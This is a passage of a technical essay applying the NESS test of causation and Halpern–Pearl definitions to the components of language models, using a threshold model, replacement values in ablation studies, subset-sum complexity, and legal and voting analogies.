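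When gains are fixed, adding every suppressor at once lowers a set's total the most. If *N* is the combined size of the suppressors' gains, a set is therefore strongly sufficient when its positive gains add up to more than *T* + *N*. In the example, this threshold is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, so the component with gain 5 is not strongly sufficient alone, but it is together with the component with gain 1. In effect, strong sufficiency removes suppressors as candidate causes and raises the threshold by *N*. Every but-for cause with a positive gain still passes the test, because the set of all positive contributors is not strongly sufficient without it. If the components respond to one another, this calculation no longer works, and a researcher might have to test every combination of additions.

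#### Which contexts?

Halpern concedes that the definition is probably too strong because it requires sufficiency in every context. He imagines a vote that officials would call off in bad weather. The weather is fine, A votes for Mr B, and Mr B wins. No set of votes would produce a winner in bad weather, so no set is sufficient in every context, and under the definition Mr B's victory has no causes.

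In a language model, the context is the prompt. Taken literally, the definition would require 101 components, with the values they had on "The Colosseum is in", to produce "Rome" on every possible prompt. That would include prompts on which the other 199 components strongly promote another word.

Halpern therefore weakens the test so that the set has to be sufficient only in a chosen collection of contexts, which must include more than the actual prompt. If the only context is "The Colosseum is in", the model outputs "Rome" without any intervention, so the empty set is already strongly sufficient, NT3 always fails, and nothing is a cause. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers finds the same flaw in one of the twelve definitions he compares, which no event can satisfy because the result would have to both occur and not occur.

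The collection therefore needs a second prompt that gives a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". Halpern also uses a pair of contexts in a theorem relating his test to the Halpern–Pearl definition. The actual prompt again imposes no restriction, so sufficiency depends only on the Louvre prompt. The components in the set take their Colosseum values, and the rest of the network runs on the Louvre prompt. The set is sufficient if the model then outputs "Rome".

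Interpretability researchers already run this experiment when they copy activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. A standard denoising experiment is weaker than Halpern's test in two ways. First, it doesn't check that the set stays sufficient as more clean activations are copied in. If three components have gains of 5, 1 and −3, copying in the first restores the output, so a researcher who stopped there would call it sufficient, but also copying in the third loses the output again. Second, denoising by itself doesn't show that each member is necessary to the set, which requires more runs with the member being tested left at its corrupted value.

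Beckers (2020) argues in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that Halpern's test is not a correct version of Wright's, because it misses some but-for causes. In his example, a trainee assassin is supposed to shoot someone, and a supervisor will shoot if the trainee doesn't. The trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor fires. The victim would have lived if the supervisor had not fired, yet the supervisor's shot fails Halpern's test because the victim dies in every context, whether or not the trainee shoots, so the empty set is sufficient. This is a defect in the general definition, but it matters less for a language model, where a researcher can nearly always find a second prompt with a different answer.

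### Enough whatever the others do

Beckers took his definition of sufficiency from Wright's 2011 account of a causal law, in which the listed conditions bring about the result "regardless of the state of any other conditions". A set of events is sufficient if the equation for the result gives that result whatever values the variables outside the set take. An event that happened is a *direct NESS cause* if it and some other actual events are together sufficient, and those other events are not sufficient without it. A NESS cause is either a direct NESS cause or the start of a chain of direct NESS causes.

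Beckers compares several meanings of "sufficient" in his other paper. Suppose *Y* copies *A*, and *A* copies *X*. If nobody interferes, setting *X* to 1 makes *Y* equal 1, which he calls weak sufficiency. But *X* = 1 is not *directly* sufficient for *Y* = 1, because someone could force *A* to 0. Beckers also defines an intermediate notion that counts *X* as sufficient because it settles *A* and *Y* together. He calls this strong sufficiency, but it differs from Halpern's notion of the same name. He prefers a definition of causation based on this intermediate notion, since direct sufficiency can pick out only variables that appear in the result's own equation. In the threshold model, every component adds to the margin directly, so this restriction excludes none of them.

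He also distinguishes two meanings of "necessary". The set might stop being sufficient when the candidate is removed from it, or when the candidate takes some particular other value. Under direct sufficiency the two meanings are equivalent, because a candidate outside the set can already take any value.

#### A switch between two routes

One of Beckers's examples raises a difficulty that he doesn't discuss. A result occurs if *B* and *C* both occur, or if *A* occurs and *C* doesn't, so *C* works like a switch between two routes. Beckers points out that if all three occur, *C* is a direct NESS cause, because *B* and *C* together are sufficient whether or not *A* occurs, and *B* alone is not. *C* counts as a cause even though the result would have occurred without it.

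By the same reasoning, *A* is also a cause, even though *C* had switched off *A*'s route and so *A* did nothing. *A* and *B* are sufficient whether or not *C* occurs, and *B* alone is not. The fixed-value rule and Halpern's test also count *A* as a cause if "absent" is the replacement value for all three. Halpern's treatment of the poison suggests fixing this by adding a variable for each route. Once the model includes the fact that *A*'s route was inactive, *A* and *B* plus that fact no longer guarantee the result, so *A* fails Halpern's test. Beckers's definition excludes *A* too, because no chain of direct causes now runs from *A* to the result. The problem doesn't arise under the fixed-value rule or strong sufficiency when gains are fixed and additive, because an idle component then has a gain of zero. A real network can contain such switches, and a researcher who models it too coarsely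 could count an idle component as a cause.

#### Measuring from the lowest possible contribution

To apply the any-value rule to the threshold model, it is enough to check the worst case, in which every component outside the set pushes as hard as it can towards the rival token. Let $l_i$ be the lowest contribution component *i* could make, measured from its replacement value in the same way as its gain. The lowest margin that a set *S* could leave is

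$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i + \sum_{i \notin S} l_i - T \;=\; \sum_{i \in S} (g_i - l_i) - \Big(T - \sum_{i} l_i\Big).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the original margin formula, except that each gain is now $g_i - l_i$, the difference between the component's actual contribution and its lowest possible one, and the threshold has risen to match. The replacement values cancel, because changing one shifts $g_i$ and $l_i$ by the same amount. Applying the any-value rule therefore requires deciding which values are possible, but not choosing a replacement value.

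If no component in the earlier example can contribute less than −4, the gains of 5, 1 and −3 become 9, 5 and 1 when measured from that minimum, and the threshold becomes 2.5 + 12 = 14.5. The three new gains add up to 15, but removing any component leaves at most 14. Only the full set is sufficient, so every component is a cause of the output. This includes the suppressor, with its original gain of −3, because it could have lowered the output further.

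| Rule | Minimal sufficient set | Causes under Wright's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replacement values | {5} | 5 and 1 |
| Halpern's strong sufficiency | {5, 1} | 5 and 1 |
| Any values down to −4 | {5, 1, −3} | 5, 1 and −3 |

The suppressor would not have counted if its contribution had been close enough to its lowest possible value. If that value were −3.2, the contribution could have fallen by only another 0.2, less than the margin of 0.5, so {5, 1} would have been sufficient whatever the suppressor did.

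It is hard to accept that a component caused "Rome" by promoting "Paris" only moderately. People do sometimes say that a bill passed partly because a politician who opposed it declined to block it, which makes sense if the politician could realistically have done so. Whether the same reasoning applies to an attention head depends on whether the head could realistically have promoted "Paris" more strongly, or whether the stronger value is just a number that a researcher could have typed in.

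#### What happens without a limit

In the running example, 101 components suffice under the fixed-value rule. The any-value rule raises that number as the range of possible values widens:

| Lowest possible contribution | Gain measured from there | Components needed out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the replacement value) | 0.02 | 101 |
| −0.01 | 0.03 | 168 |
| −1 | 1.02 | 297 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 300 |

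In the last row, any one component could cancel the whole margin of 3.99. Only the full set guarantees "Rome", so every component is necessary for that guarantee. If contributions have no lower limit, this happens whatever the margin is. Every component then passes the test, even an idle backup that contributed nothing, because it could have prevented the output. The test therefore can't distinguish causes from other components. Beckers avoids this problem because he assumes, for simplicity, that each variable has only finitely many possible values.

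In most current transformers, the outputs of heads and neurons are limited because each layer rescales its input before using it. But these limits may be far beyond anything ordinary text produces, and one head at its limit might well overturn most of the network's outputs.

Hadad and colleagues use a more useful range, in which the components outside a circuit can take only values that some input near a set of reference inputs would produce. They tested this on small image classifiers with software that proves properties of networks, so the guarantee covers every value in the range, not just a sample. They required the circuit's scores to stay within a tolerance of the full model's, which is slightly different from requiring the same answer. Finding one circuit took between three minutes and an hour and a half on average, depending on the dataset. When they instead replaced the outside components'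 values with zeros or averages, finding a circuit took under a second, but the circuits often failed the stricter check.

Their range also requires all the outside values to come from the same input. This is an advantage because the 199 other components in a real network may never reach their lowest contributions on the same prompt, so adding up their separate minimums can overstate how far they could lower the total. However, the restriction can make sufficiency non-monotonic, meaning that a sufficient set may stop being sufficient when a component is added. Fixing the added component at its actual value can create a mixture that no single input produces and that the original guarantee didn't cover. Hadad and colleagues recover monotonicity by assuming that any mixture of possible values is itself possible.

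Legal cases raise the same question of what was possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers two polluters who discharge 15 and 13 units when 14 are enough to cause harm. If the first polluter has only an on-off switch, the second polluter's 13 units are not a cause, because the first can discharge only 15 units, which are enough alone, or none, which leaves too little for harm. If the first polluter can choose any amount, the 13 units are a cause, because they would have made the difference alongside 4 units. The paper argues that the model should reflect the options the polluter really had, and that this modelling choice also affects NESS. The second verdict is hard to reconcile with NT1 because the first polluter never discharged exactly 4 units. Reconciling them requires Wright's description of the 15 units as "at least 4".

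### Which replacement value answers which question

The fixed-value rule and strong sufficiency both need a replacement value for every component. For strong sufficiency, the second prompt supplies these values. Different replacement values can yield different causes, because each choice of values corresponds to a different question about the output.

| Replacement value | What the gain measures | Question it answers |
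|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | What did this component add, compared with silence? |
| Average over many prompts | How far the output departed from its usual value | What did the component do on this prompt that it doesn't usually do? |
| Value on another chosen prompt | The difference between the two prompts | Why did the model say "Rome" here and "Paris" there? |

#### Zero

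Measuring the running example against zero gives larger gains and a higher threshold. Its smallest sufficient sets grow from 101 components to 221, although the actual run is the same. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, in practice, zeroing also required researchers to keep more components to preserve performance.

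That paper gives another reason, which fixed gains don't capture. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can put the running total in a state that did not occur in training, so later components may stop working properly. The researcher then has to keep the irrelevant component to avoid the disturbance, and the fixed-value rule would count it as a cause because of damage done by the experiment.

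Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage *spoofing* and distinguish it from *deletion*, the loss of the information that the component carried. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that least harms the model's predictions on the task. They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, this constant did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 33% as much as using the average, and 18% as much as using the component's value on a random prompt. Since their constant carries no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute all the extra harm to spoofing. This is good evidence that zeroing greatly exaggerates what a typical component contributed, at least on that task.

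#### The average

When researchers replace a component's output with an average, the result of the NESS test depends on which prompts they average over. An average over questions about capital cities preserves the information that the prompt asks about a capital, while an average over general text does not. A component that detects such questions could therefore pass the test when the average comes from general text and fail it when the average comes from other questions about capitals.

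The average can also be a value that the component never takes. If a head outputs either 0 or 10, its average might be 5, and later components may never have received a 5. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this sort of problem but still prefers averages to values from a paired prompt, because swapping in paired values misses any part of the mechanism that behaves the same way on both prompts, even if the task depends on it. In early experiments, using paired values made it easier to find circuits that scored well, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

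#### Another prompt

That paper treats this as a drawback, but Heimersheim and Nanda see it as a way to ask a precise question. They compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds components that handle which leader it is. It does not find components that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country, because they do the same thing in both cases. Their gains are zero, so with these two prompts they can't pass under the fixed-value rule or under strong sufficiency. Excluding them is right if the question is why the model said "Germany" and not "America", but wrong if the question is why it named a country at all.

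A well-chosen second prompt also ensures that there is something to explain. If every component takes its value from "The Louvre is in", the network is running on that prompt, so "Paris" leads and *T* is above zero. Values from random prompts do not guarantee this. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that writes mathematical formulas, and found that it usually still produced the sine operator where the original formula had one, even after the researchers had replaced the values of all its components with values from other inputs. In the threshold model, this means that *T* is negative. The empty set is then the only minimal sufficient set, so no component belongs to one. The paper rightly advises checking for this before looking for a circuit.

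The choice of replacement can considerably change experimental results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well removing one head at a time identifies backup heads in GPT-2 small. The score is the chance that the method ranks a real backup above another head, so guessing would give 0.5. The score was 0.60 when the replacement was zero, 0.75 when it was the average, and 0.69 when it used values from random prompts.

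Some researchers now include the choice of replacement in their definitions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how much its results depend on the replacement instead of assuming that one true circuit exists. NESS verdicts also need to specify the replacement. A neuron that adds 0.05 to the margin on every prompt can be a cause of "Rome" compared with being switched off, but it is not a cause compared with its own average, because its gain is then zero.

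## Which weak contributors pass

If there are no suppressors and every component has a fixed replacement value, the NESS test reduces to arithmetic. In that case no gain is negative, so Wright's wording and the stricter wording about minimal sufficient sets give the same verdicts. These verdicts follow from the definitions and require no facts about trained networks.

### The pass condition

Take a component *i* with gain $g_i$, and let *R* be any set of the other components. Adding *i* makes *R* sufficient if *R* has a total gain of at most *T* but *R* and *i* together have more than *T*. So component *i* passes exactly when

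$$T - g_i < \sum_{j \in R} g_j \le T \quad \text{for some set } R \text{ that does not contain } i.$$

Component *i* passes only if some combination of the others falls short of the threshold *T* by an amount small enough for *i* to make up. If *i* has a gain of 0.02, that shortfall can be at most 0.02. A component with a gain of zero can't make up any shortfall, so it never passes. *T* must be zero or more here, since otherwise nothing passes.

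In the running example, a component passes if some set of the others totals more than 1.99 and at most 2.01. Any 100 of the others total 2.00, so all 300 components pass.

Every minimal sufficient set has exactly 101 members, and any 101 components will do. The number of such sets is

$$\binom{300}{101} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{81}.$$

Each component belongs to 101/300, or about a third, of the sufficient sets of 101 components. Removing component 17 breaks the sets that contain it but leaves the rest intact, so the model still outputs "Rome". NESS does not single out one set as the one that produced that output.

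### A small gain that never matters

Small contributors don't always pass. Suppose three components have gains of 5, 5 and 1, and *T* is 4.5. For the 1 to pass, the two 5s would have to supply a total above 3.5 and no higher than 4.5, but they can only supply 0, 5 or 10. The 1 raises the margin from 5.5 to 6.5, but it never completes a sufficient set. Each 5 passes because it is enough alone.

Luxembourg was in this position between 1958 and 1973, when the Council of the European Economic Community voted by qualified majority on proposals from the Commission. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed twelve of the seventeen votes. Luxembourg could make the difference only if the other countries supplied exactly eleven, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

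Now split one of the 5s into five units of 1. The gains are 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 11, and the margin is still 6.5. But the original 1 now passes, because four of the new units total 4, which is inside its window. The minimal sufficient sets are the remaining 5 by itself and any five of the six 1s. So the verdict on the original 1 has changed from "not a cause" to "cause" although its own contribution, the total and the threshold are all the same. (Wright would have counted it from the start, by describing a large contribution as "at least" the amount needed.)

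### Heads, neurons or features

Before applying the test, an interpretability researcher has to decide what counts as one component. Suppose the 5 that splits is a whole layer of neurons, the other 5 is an attention head, and the 1 is a second, weaker head. The weaker head is a cause if the researcher lists the layer's neurons separately, but not if the researcher treats the layer as one component.

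As long as every part has a gain of zero or more, the effects of splitting are predictable. Splitting one component never makes a different component fail, because any set that contained the whole can contain all of its parts instead. And a component passes exactly when at least one of its parts passes:

- If the whole completes some set *R*, add its parts to *R* one at a time. The part that carries the total past *T* passes.
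- If a part completes some set *R*, take out of *R* any other parts of the same component. What is left still totals at most *T*, and adding the whole component takes it past *T*.

Finer units can therefore add causes, but they can't make a cause found at the coarser level disappear entirely.

That reassurance fails if the parts have gains of opposite signs, as the neurons in a real layer generally do. Suppose the layer's gain of 5 comes from one neuron with a gain of 10 and another with a gain of −5. Under strong sufficiency, the negative neuron raises the threshold from 4.5 to 9.5, so the neuron with a gain of 10 is now the only minimal strongly sufficient set. The head with a gain of 5 no longer passes, although it did when the layer counted as one component. A finer list of components can therefore remove causes as well as add them.

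A reasonable rule is to split components into the smallest parts that the model computes separately, and no further. A layer can be split into neurons, just as the sewage in a creek can be split into separate amounts. A single neuron with a gain of 5 should not be split into five pieces of 1, because the model doesn't compute those pieces. This rule is harder to apply to learned features, because the model has no fixed list of them. A researcher who trains a larger feature-finding network may get several narrow features where a smaller network gave one broad feature. Whether an unrelated weak head passes the NESS test could then depend on a choice the researcher made for other reasons. At the least, anyone reporting that a weak component failed should say which units they used and check whether it still fails when they split the largest components.

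### A guarantee for small contributors

The component with a gain of 1 failed because the others were too large to leave a gap it could fill. Enough small contributors can always adjust the total finely enough to leave such a gap. More exactly, when the output occurred and no gain is negative, a component with a positive gain passes if that component and all others no larger than it together contribute at least as much as the largest single component.

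To prove this, let *g* be the candidate's gain, and call a component small if its gain is at most *g*. We build the set *R* as follows.

1. Start with nothing and add the components larger than *g* one at a time, stopping before the first that would take the total past *T*.
2. Consider the gap between the total so far and *T*. If some large component didn't fit, the gap is smaller than that component's gain, and the small components together contribute at least that much. If all the large ones fit, the small ones must together contribute more than the gap, because the output occurred. Either way, the small components, including the candidate, have more than enough gain to fill the gap.
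3. Add the small components other than the candidate, one at a time, until the gap is less than *g*. They can always get it that low, since only the candidate's own *g* is missing. They can't overshoot, because each one reduces the gap by at most *g*.

The gap is now at least zero and less than *g*, so the candidate closes it and passes.

For example, suppose a network has one head with a gain of 2 and 300 neurons with gains of 0.01. The neurons together contribute 3, which is more than the head, so every neuron passes whatever the threshold was, provided that the output occurred. With only 150 neurons, they contribute 1.5 and the guarantee no longer applies. Whether a neuron passes then depends on *T*:

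| T | What the others can supply just below T | Does each neuron pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 neurons, total 1.20 | yes |
| 1.8 | at most 149 neurons, total 1.49 | no |
| 2.2 | the head and 20 neurons, total 2.20 | yes |

When the threshold is 1.8, the neurons can't reach it without the head, which is enough by itself. Oddly, raising the threshold first makes the neurons fail the test and then makes them pass again. This happens because passing depends on the gaps between possible totals, and here there is a gap from 1.5 to 2.

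The guarantee's condition is stronger than necessary. With gains of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the two smallest components contribute 2 together, much less than 8, yet each passes at every threshold from 0 up to the total of 16. They pass because no larger component exceeds the sum of all the components smaller than it (2 is no more than 1 + 1, 4 is no more than 1 + 1 + 2, and so on). The proof is the same, except that the first step goes through the large components in descending order and skips any that don't fit. If a larger component does exceed the sum of those smaller than it, the candidate fails at some threshold, as the 150 neurons do at 1.8.

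### Why the general case is hard

When the guarantee doesn't apply, a researcher must check whether any combination of the other components has a total within the window. This is a version of the *subset-sum problem*, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target.

Suppose a candidate has a gain of 1, the other four gains are 31, 47, 58 and 92, and *T* is 137. The candidate passes NESS only if some of the other gains add up to more than 136 and at most 137, which for whole numbers means exactly 137. No combination does, so the candidate fails. If *T* were 136, it would pass, because 31, 47 and 58 add up to 136.

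Four numbers have only sixteen combinations to try, but 299 other components have about 10⁹⁰. Any subset-sum puzzle with positive whole numbers can be turned into a NESS question in this way, and subset-sum is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that seem equally hard.

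*Dynamic programming* solves the problem when the gains are whole multiples of some convenient unit. It lists the totals that combinations can reach, rather than the combinations themselves. It starts with a total of 0 and goes through the components, adding each gain to every total found so far and discarding duplicates and anything above *T*. It then checks whether any total falls in the window. In the running example, with a unit of 0.01, only 202 totals are possible, so the method needs at most about 60,000 additions.

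However, measured gains aren't multiples of 0.01, and every extra decimal place makes the list about ten times as long. Rounding each gain to the nearest 0.00001 still needs only about 60 million additions. The rounding errors could total as much as 0.0015 over 299 components, which matters if the window is very narrow. A researcher can confirm a pass by adding the exact gains of the set the method found. A failure is less certain, because rounding may have pushed a qualifying total just outside the window.

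Computation is probably not the main obstacle for networks that resemble the running example. The hard cases combine a tiny candidate with large, uneven gains that need many digits to write down. If there are many small contributors, we can use the guarantee to decide whether the candidate passes by sorting and adding.

### Does anything with a positive gain pass?

The NESS test counts all 300 components in the running example as causes, which may be too many. It would exclude a 301st component with a gain of 0.005, but only because the other 300 gains are identical. Those components can total 2.00 or 2.02 but nothing in between, and adding 0.005 to 2.00 isn't enough to get past 2.01. If their gains varied even slightly, the roughly 4 × 10⁸¹ sets of 100 components would have a huge number of different totals close to 2.00. One of those totals would almost certainly be less than a billionth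 below 2.01, so a component with a gain of one billionth would pass.

Such a gain needn't reflect anything the model has learned about Rome. Suppose the model has 1,000 components that have nothing to do with the question, and their outputs on this prompt differ from their averages by chance. Roughly half will slightly favour "Rome" and the rest "Paris". Under strong sufficiency, those that favour "Rome" pass as causes, while those that favour "Paris" are suppressors and raise the threshold. If the researcher calculated the averages from a different sample of prompts, some components would favour the other answer.

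In a network with many active components and irregular gains, a component almost always passes the NESS test if its gain is positive and fails if it is negative. The researcher must already know the gains to run the test, so it adds hardly any information about which components matter. It distinguishes between positive contributors mainly when they are few and uneven in size, as with 5, 5 and 1.

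The problem is smaller for sparse features, which are inactive on most prompts. If the replacement value is zero, an inactive feature has a gain of zero and fails, so the test rules out most of the list. If the replacement value is the feature's average, an inactive feature can pass. Suppose a feature adds 0.003 on average to the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome", but is inactive on this prompt. Compared with its average, its inactivity adds 0.003 to the margin of "Rome" over "Paris", so the feature can pass as a cause of "Rome".

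Beckers's stricter version of NESS does not exclude the noise in the threshold model. It also requires the candidate to make a difference, meaning that at some other value the candidate would not have been a NESS cause by the same route. Every component that passes NESS automatically meets this condition, because at the lowest contribution it could make, its gain measured from that minimum is zero, so it is not a NESS cause at that value.

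The *Shapley value*, a standard way of dividing credit for a joint result, is a graded measure that handles weak contributors better than NESS. Lando and Schweizer point out that it uses the same marginal contributions as NESS but averages them, whereas NESS requires only one that is decisive. For a yes-or-no output, a component's share is the fraction of random orders in which adding it carries the total past *T*. Each of the 300 components has a share of 1/300. If the gains varied slightly, an extra component with a gain of 0.0001 would pass NESS but get only about 1/200 of an ordinary component's share.

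Shapley values still depend on how the network is divided into units, even though they are averages. With gains of 5, 5 and 1, each 5 has a Shapley value of 1/2 and the 1 has a value of 0. If one of the 5s is split into five units of gain 1, the intact 5 has a value of 5/7 and each of the six 1s has 1/21. The five new units have a total value of 5/21, less than half that of the component they replaced.

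### Causation first, responsibility second

Wright doesn't consider it a defect that NESS finds many causes, because he relies on the limits on liability to deal with trivial contributions. Wright and Puppe object to words like "substantial" and "material" partly because these terms mix a judgement about responsibility into the question of what caused what.

Keren-Paz and Wright (2019), in *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse*, apply the distinction to harms with thousands of contributors. Their main case is *Paroline v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2014. The victim sought about $3.4 million from one of the thousands of people who had possessed images of her abuse, and nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller without him. The majority called it indisputable that he was part of what caused her losses, but held that he should pay only an amount in keeping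 with his relative role, neither severe nor nominal.

Keren-Paz and Wright think the majority confused whether a possessor was a cause of the harm with how much that possessor should pay. The majority did not want one possessor to pay for everything that thousands had done, so it called the causal test a fiction. In their view, someone who satisfies NESS was a cause, and it is a fiction to deny it.

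Keren-Paz and Wright also reject the idea that each contributor causes only a small slice of the harm. English courts take this approach to some illnesses that worsen with exposure, such as asbestosis, and treat a later exposure as the cause of only the extra severity. Keren-Paz and Wright reply that the victim has a single emotional state at any moment, and that everyone who contributed to it is a cause of the whole. In the running example, the margin of 3.99 can be divided among the components, since each added 0.02, but the choice of "Rome" cannot.

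#### When the law ignores a contribution

Section 36 of the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts* excludes trivial contributors from liability. The Supreme Court of the United States summarises them as people whose contribution to a causal set "pales by comparison to the other contributions". The Court also quotes a note to section 27, which says it would be "obviously untenable" to conclude that none of two dozen small contributions was a cause. The two passages are compatible because the note is about causation and section 36 is about liability, so under the Restatement a trivial contributor can be a cause without being liable.

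Keren-Paz and Wright would excuse a contributor only if its contribution would have done little or no harm by itself, was not a but-for cause, and was trivial compared with the other *individual* contributions. Comparing it with the total instead would excuse everyone whenever there were enough contributors. In the running example, a gain of 0.02 looks negligible because it is a third of one per cent of the total, but it is as large as any other gain in the network. A gain of 0.0001 is small compared with either the total or the other gains.

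Their rule is less clear when the other contributions vary a lot. If one head contributes 2 and 300 neurons contribute 0.01 each, a neuron is trivial beside the head but not beside the other neurons. The Supreme Court faced a similar choice. It compared the possessor with the largest contributors (the original abuser and the people who distributed the images) and with everyone combined, and called his contribution "very minor" on both comparisons.

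Some lawyers object to loosening the causal requirement. Weigand (2019), in *Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, discusses Massachusetts asbestos cases, where a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that any one company's product was a but-for cause of the disease, but must show exposure that was more than "insignificant or de minimis". Weigand regards this as a special arrangement for a disease that can take decades to appear and whose threshold dose medical science can't determine. He thinks that extending it to every case with several defendants confuses contribution with causation. The reason to use NESS on a network is the same as in the cases of mills and pushed cars, where the but-for test identifies no cause even if everyone knows the threshold. Ignorance of the threshold would be a poor reason, because a researcher can measure *T*.

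Separating causation from responsibility answers the objection that 0.02 is too small to count. But researchers still need a second rule to choose which components to study, and they can't base it on who ought to pay, as courts can. One option is to ignore any gain smaller than the amount by which it changes when the replacement values are recalculated from new prompts. That would remove most of the accidental contributors and keep a gain of 0.02 that stays steady.

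### Individual voters

Political philosophers have argued about such weak contributors for decades, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result of a national election. If people are responsible only for outcomes they individually made a difference to, almost no voter is responsible for who wins. Nick (2021) writes in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* that this is why recent writers who hold citizens responsible for political decisions have mostly done so collectively. Nick argues instead that, under the NESS test, each person who voted for the winner is a cause of the result.

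Part of the argument comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a hundred people trapped in a well filling with water. Four bystanders standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise them on a lift. If exactly four step on, each deserves credit for the rescue. If five step on, no single one is needed, but it would be strange to withdraw the credit from all of them because a fifth person helped. Under NESS, any four of the five form a minimal sufficient set, so all five pass.

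The NESS test shows only that voters are causally responsible. Nick says that to be morally responsible, a person must also have acted voluntarily, been somewhat aware of the possible outcomes, and been able to weigh them. Not all philosophers seem to accept the causal claim, since some prefer group accounts. Still, the voting case supports treating a component like number 17 as a cause, because the arithmetic is the same and many people find it natural to say that every supporter helped elect the winner.

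#### Late votes and late layers

Wright held that if five units of pollution have already done the damage, two more that arrive later are not causes of it. By that reasoning, the first votes to reach a majority would preempt later ones, which would not be causes of the win. Nick replies, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that elections by convention treat all votes as equal regardless of when people cast them, and that officials declare a winner only after counting the last one. Nick accepts that where officials declare a winner early, some later votes may not be causes.

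A transformer raises the same question, since its layers add to the running total in order. In the threshold model, with fixed gains, the early layers don't preempt the late ones, even if they put "Rome" far enough ahead that the late ones weren't needed. The model chooses its token from the final total, and until then a later component could still reverse the lead. A head in the last layer can therefore pass under the same conditions as one in the first.

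#### People who stay at home

Nick goes further and says that non-voters can also pass if there were enough of them to have changed the result. Only those who voted against the winner are certain to fail. This can't be right if every citizen's replacement value is staying at home, because a non-voter's gain is then zero. It makes sense if we consider what the non-voters could have done, as under Beckers's any-value rule. The worst a citizen could do to the winner is vote for the opponent. Measured from there, a vote for the winner has a gain of 2, an abstention 1, and a vote for the opponent 0.

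Under that rule, non-voters pass even when there are too few of them to have changed the winner. Suppose a candidate wins 6–3 and two people stay at home. If both had voted for the opponent, the candidate would still have won 6–5. But five votes for the winner and the two abstentions are enough to guarantee victory, because the other four people can at most make the result 5–4. Without one of the abstentions, the other five people could force a 5–5 tie, so each non-voter belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Nick's requirement that the non-voters be numerous enough applies again only if one assumes that the people who did vote could not have voted differently.

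Nick considers it a major advantage that NESS can hold non-voters causally responsible. This would be a drawback for a network, because an inactive feature that could have promoted "Paris" is like a non-voter, and a model may have thousands of inactive features on any one prompt.

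## How NESS compares with Halpern–Pearl contingencies

NESS requires a set of actual conditions that was enough for the result. The Halpern–Pearl definitions apply the but-for test under a contingency, which means after changing some of the other facts. The two approaches pick out the same components as long as each component is simply on or off and none affects another. They diverge if either condition fails.

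### Three versions of the definition

Halpern and Pearl published the first version in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, both under the title *Causes and Explanations*. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then changed the central clause again. In every version the candidate *X* may be one event or several taken together, and it has to meet three conditions:

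- AC1: *X* and the result both happened.
- AC2: the result depends on *X* under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: *X* is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC3 requires that a cause contain no unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in AC2. Let *W* be the variables that the contingency fixes, *w* the values it gives them, and *Z* all the remaining variables, including *X*. In 2001, AC2 had two parts:

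- AC2(a): if *W* has the values *w*, and *X* has some value other than its actual one, the result does not occur.
- AC2(b): if *W* has the values *w*, and *X* has its actual value, the result occurs. It must still occur after one resets any of the variables in *Z* to their actual values.

The 2005 version keeps AC2(a) and makes AC2(b) stricter. The result must also survive when only some of the variables in *W* have the values *w* and the others go back to following their own equations. In symbols, where the arrows mean forcing variables to take values and *x* and *z* are actual values, the 2005 clause is

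$$[X \leftarrow x,\; W' \leftarrow w,\; Z' \leftarrow z] \text{ gives the result, for all } W' \subseteq W \text{ and } Z' \subseteq Z.$$

The 2001 clause requires this only for *W′* = *W*.

In both of these versions, *w* can include values that the variables never had. In the 2015 version, a contingency can only hold variables fixed at their actual values while *X* changes. AC2(b) then holds automatically, so Halpern drops it.

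AC2(b) is meant to handle preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw passes AC2(a). Billy's throw also passes AC2(a), under the contingency that Suzy did not throw. But his rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we reset the variable for that hit to its actual value under the same contingency, the bottle stays intact even though he threw. So his throw fails AC2(b). Halpern modelled strong sufficiency on this clause, since both require the result to hold even when other variables are reset to their actual values.

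The 2015 version reaches the same verdicts by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. No set of fixed facts makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects that the state in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses is impossible in the model, because Billy never misses an intact bottle.

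The 2015 version is also easier to compute. The older versions require searching for a contingency and, for each candidate, checking every way of partly undoing it. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 version. Under the 2001 version, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder.

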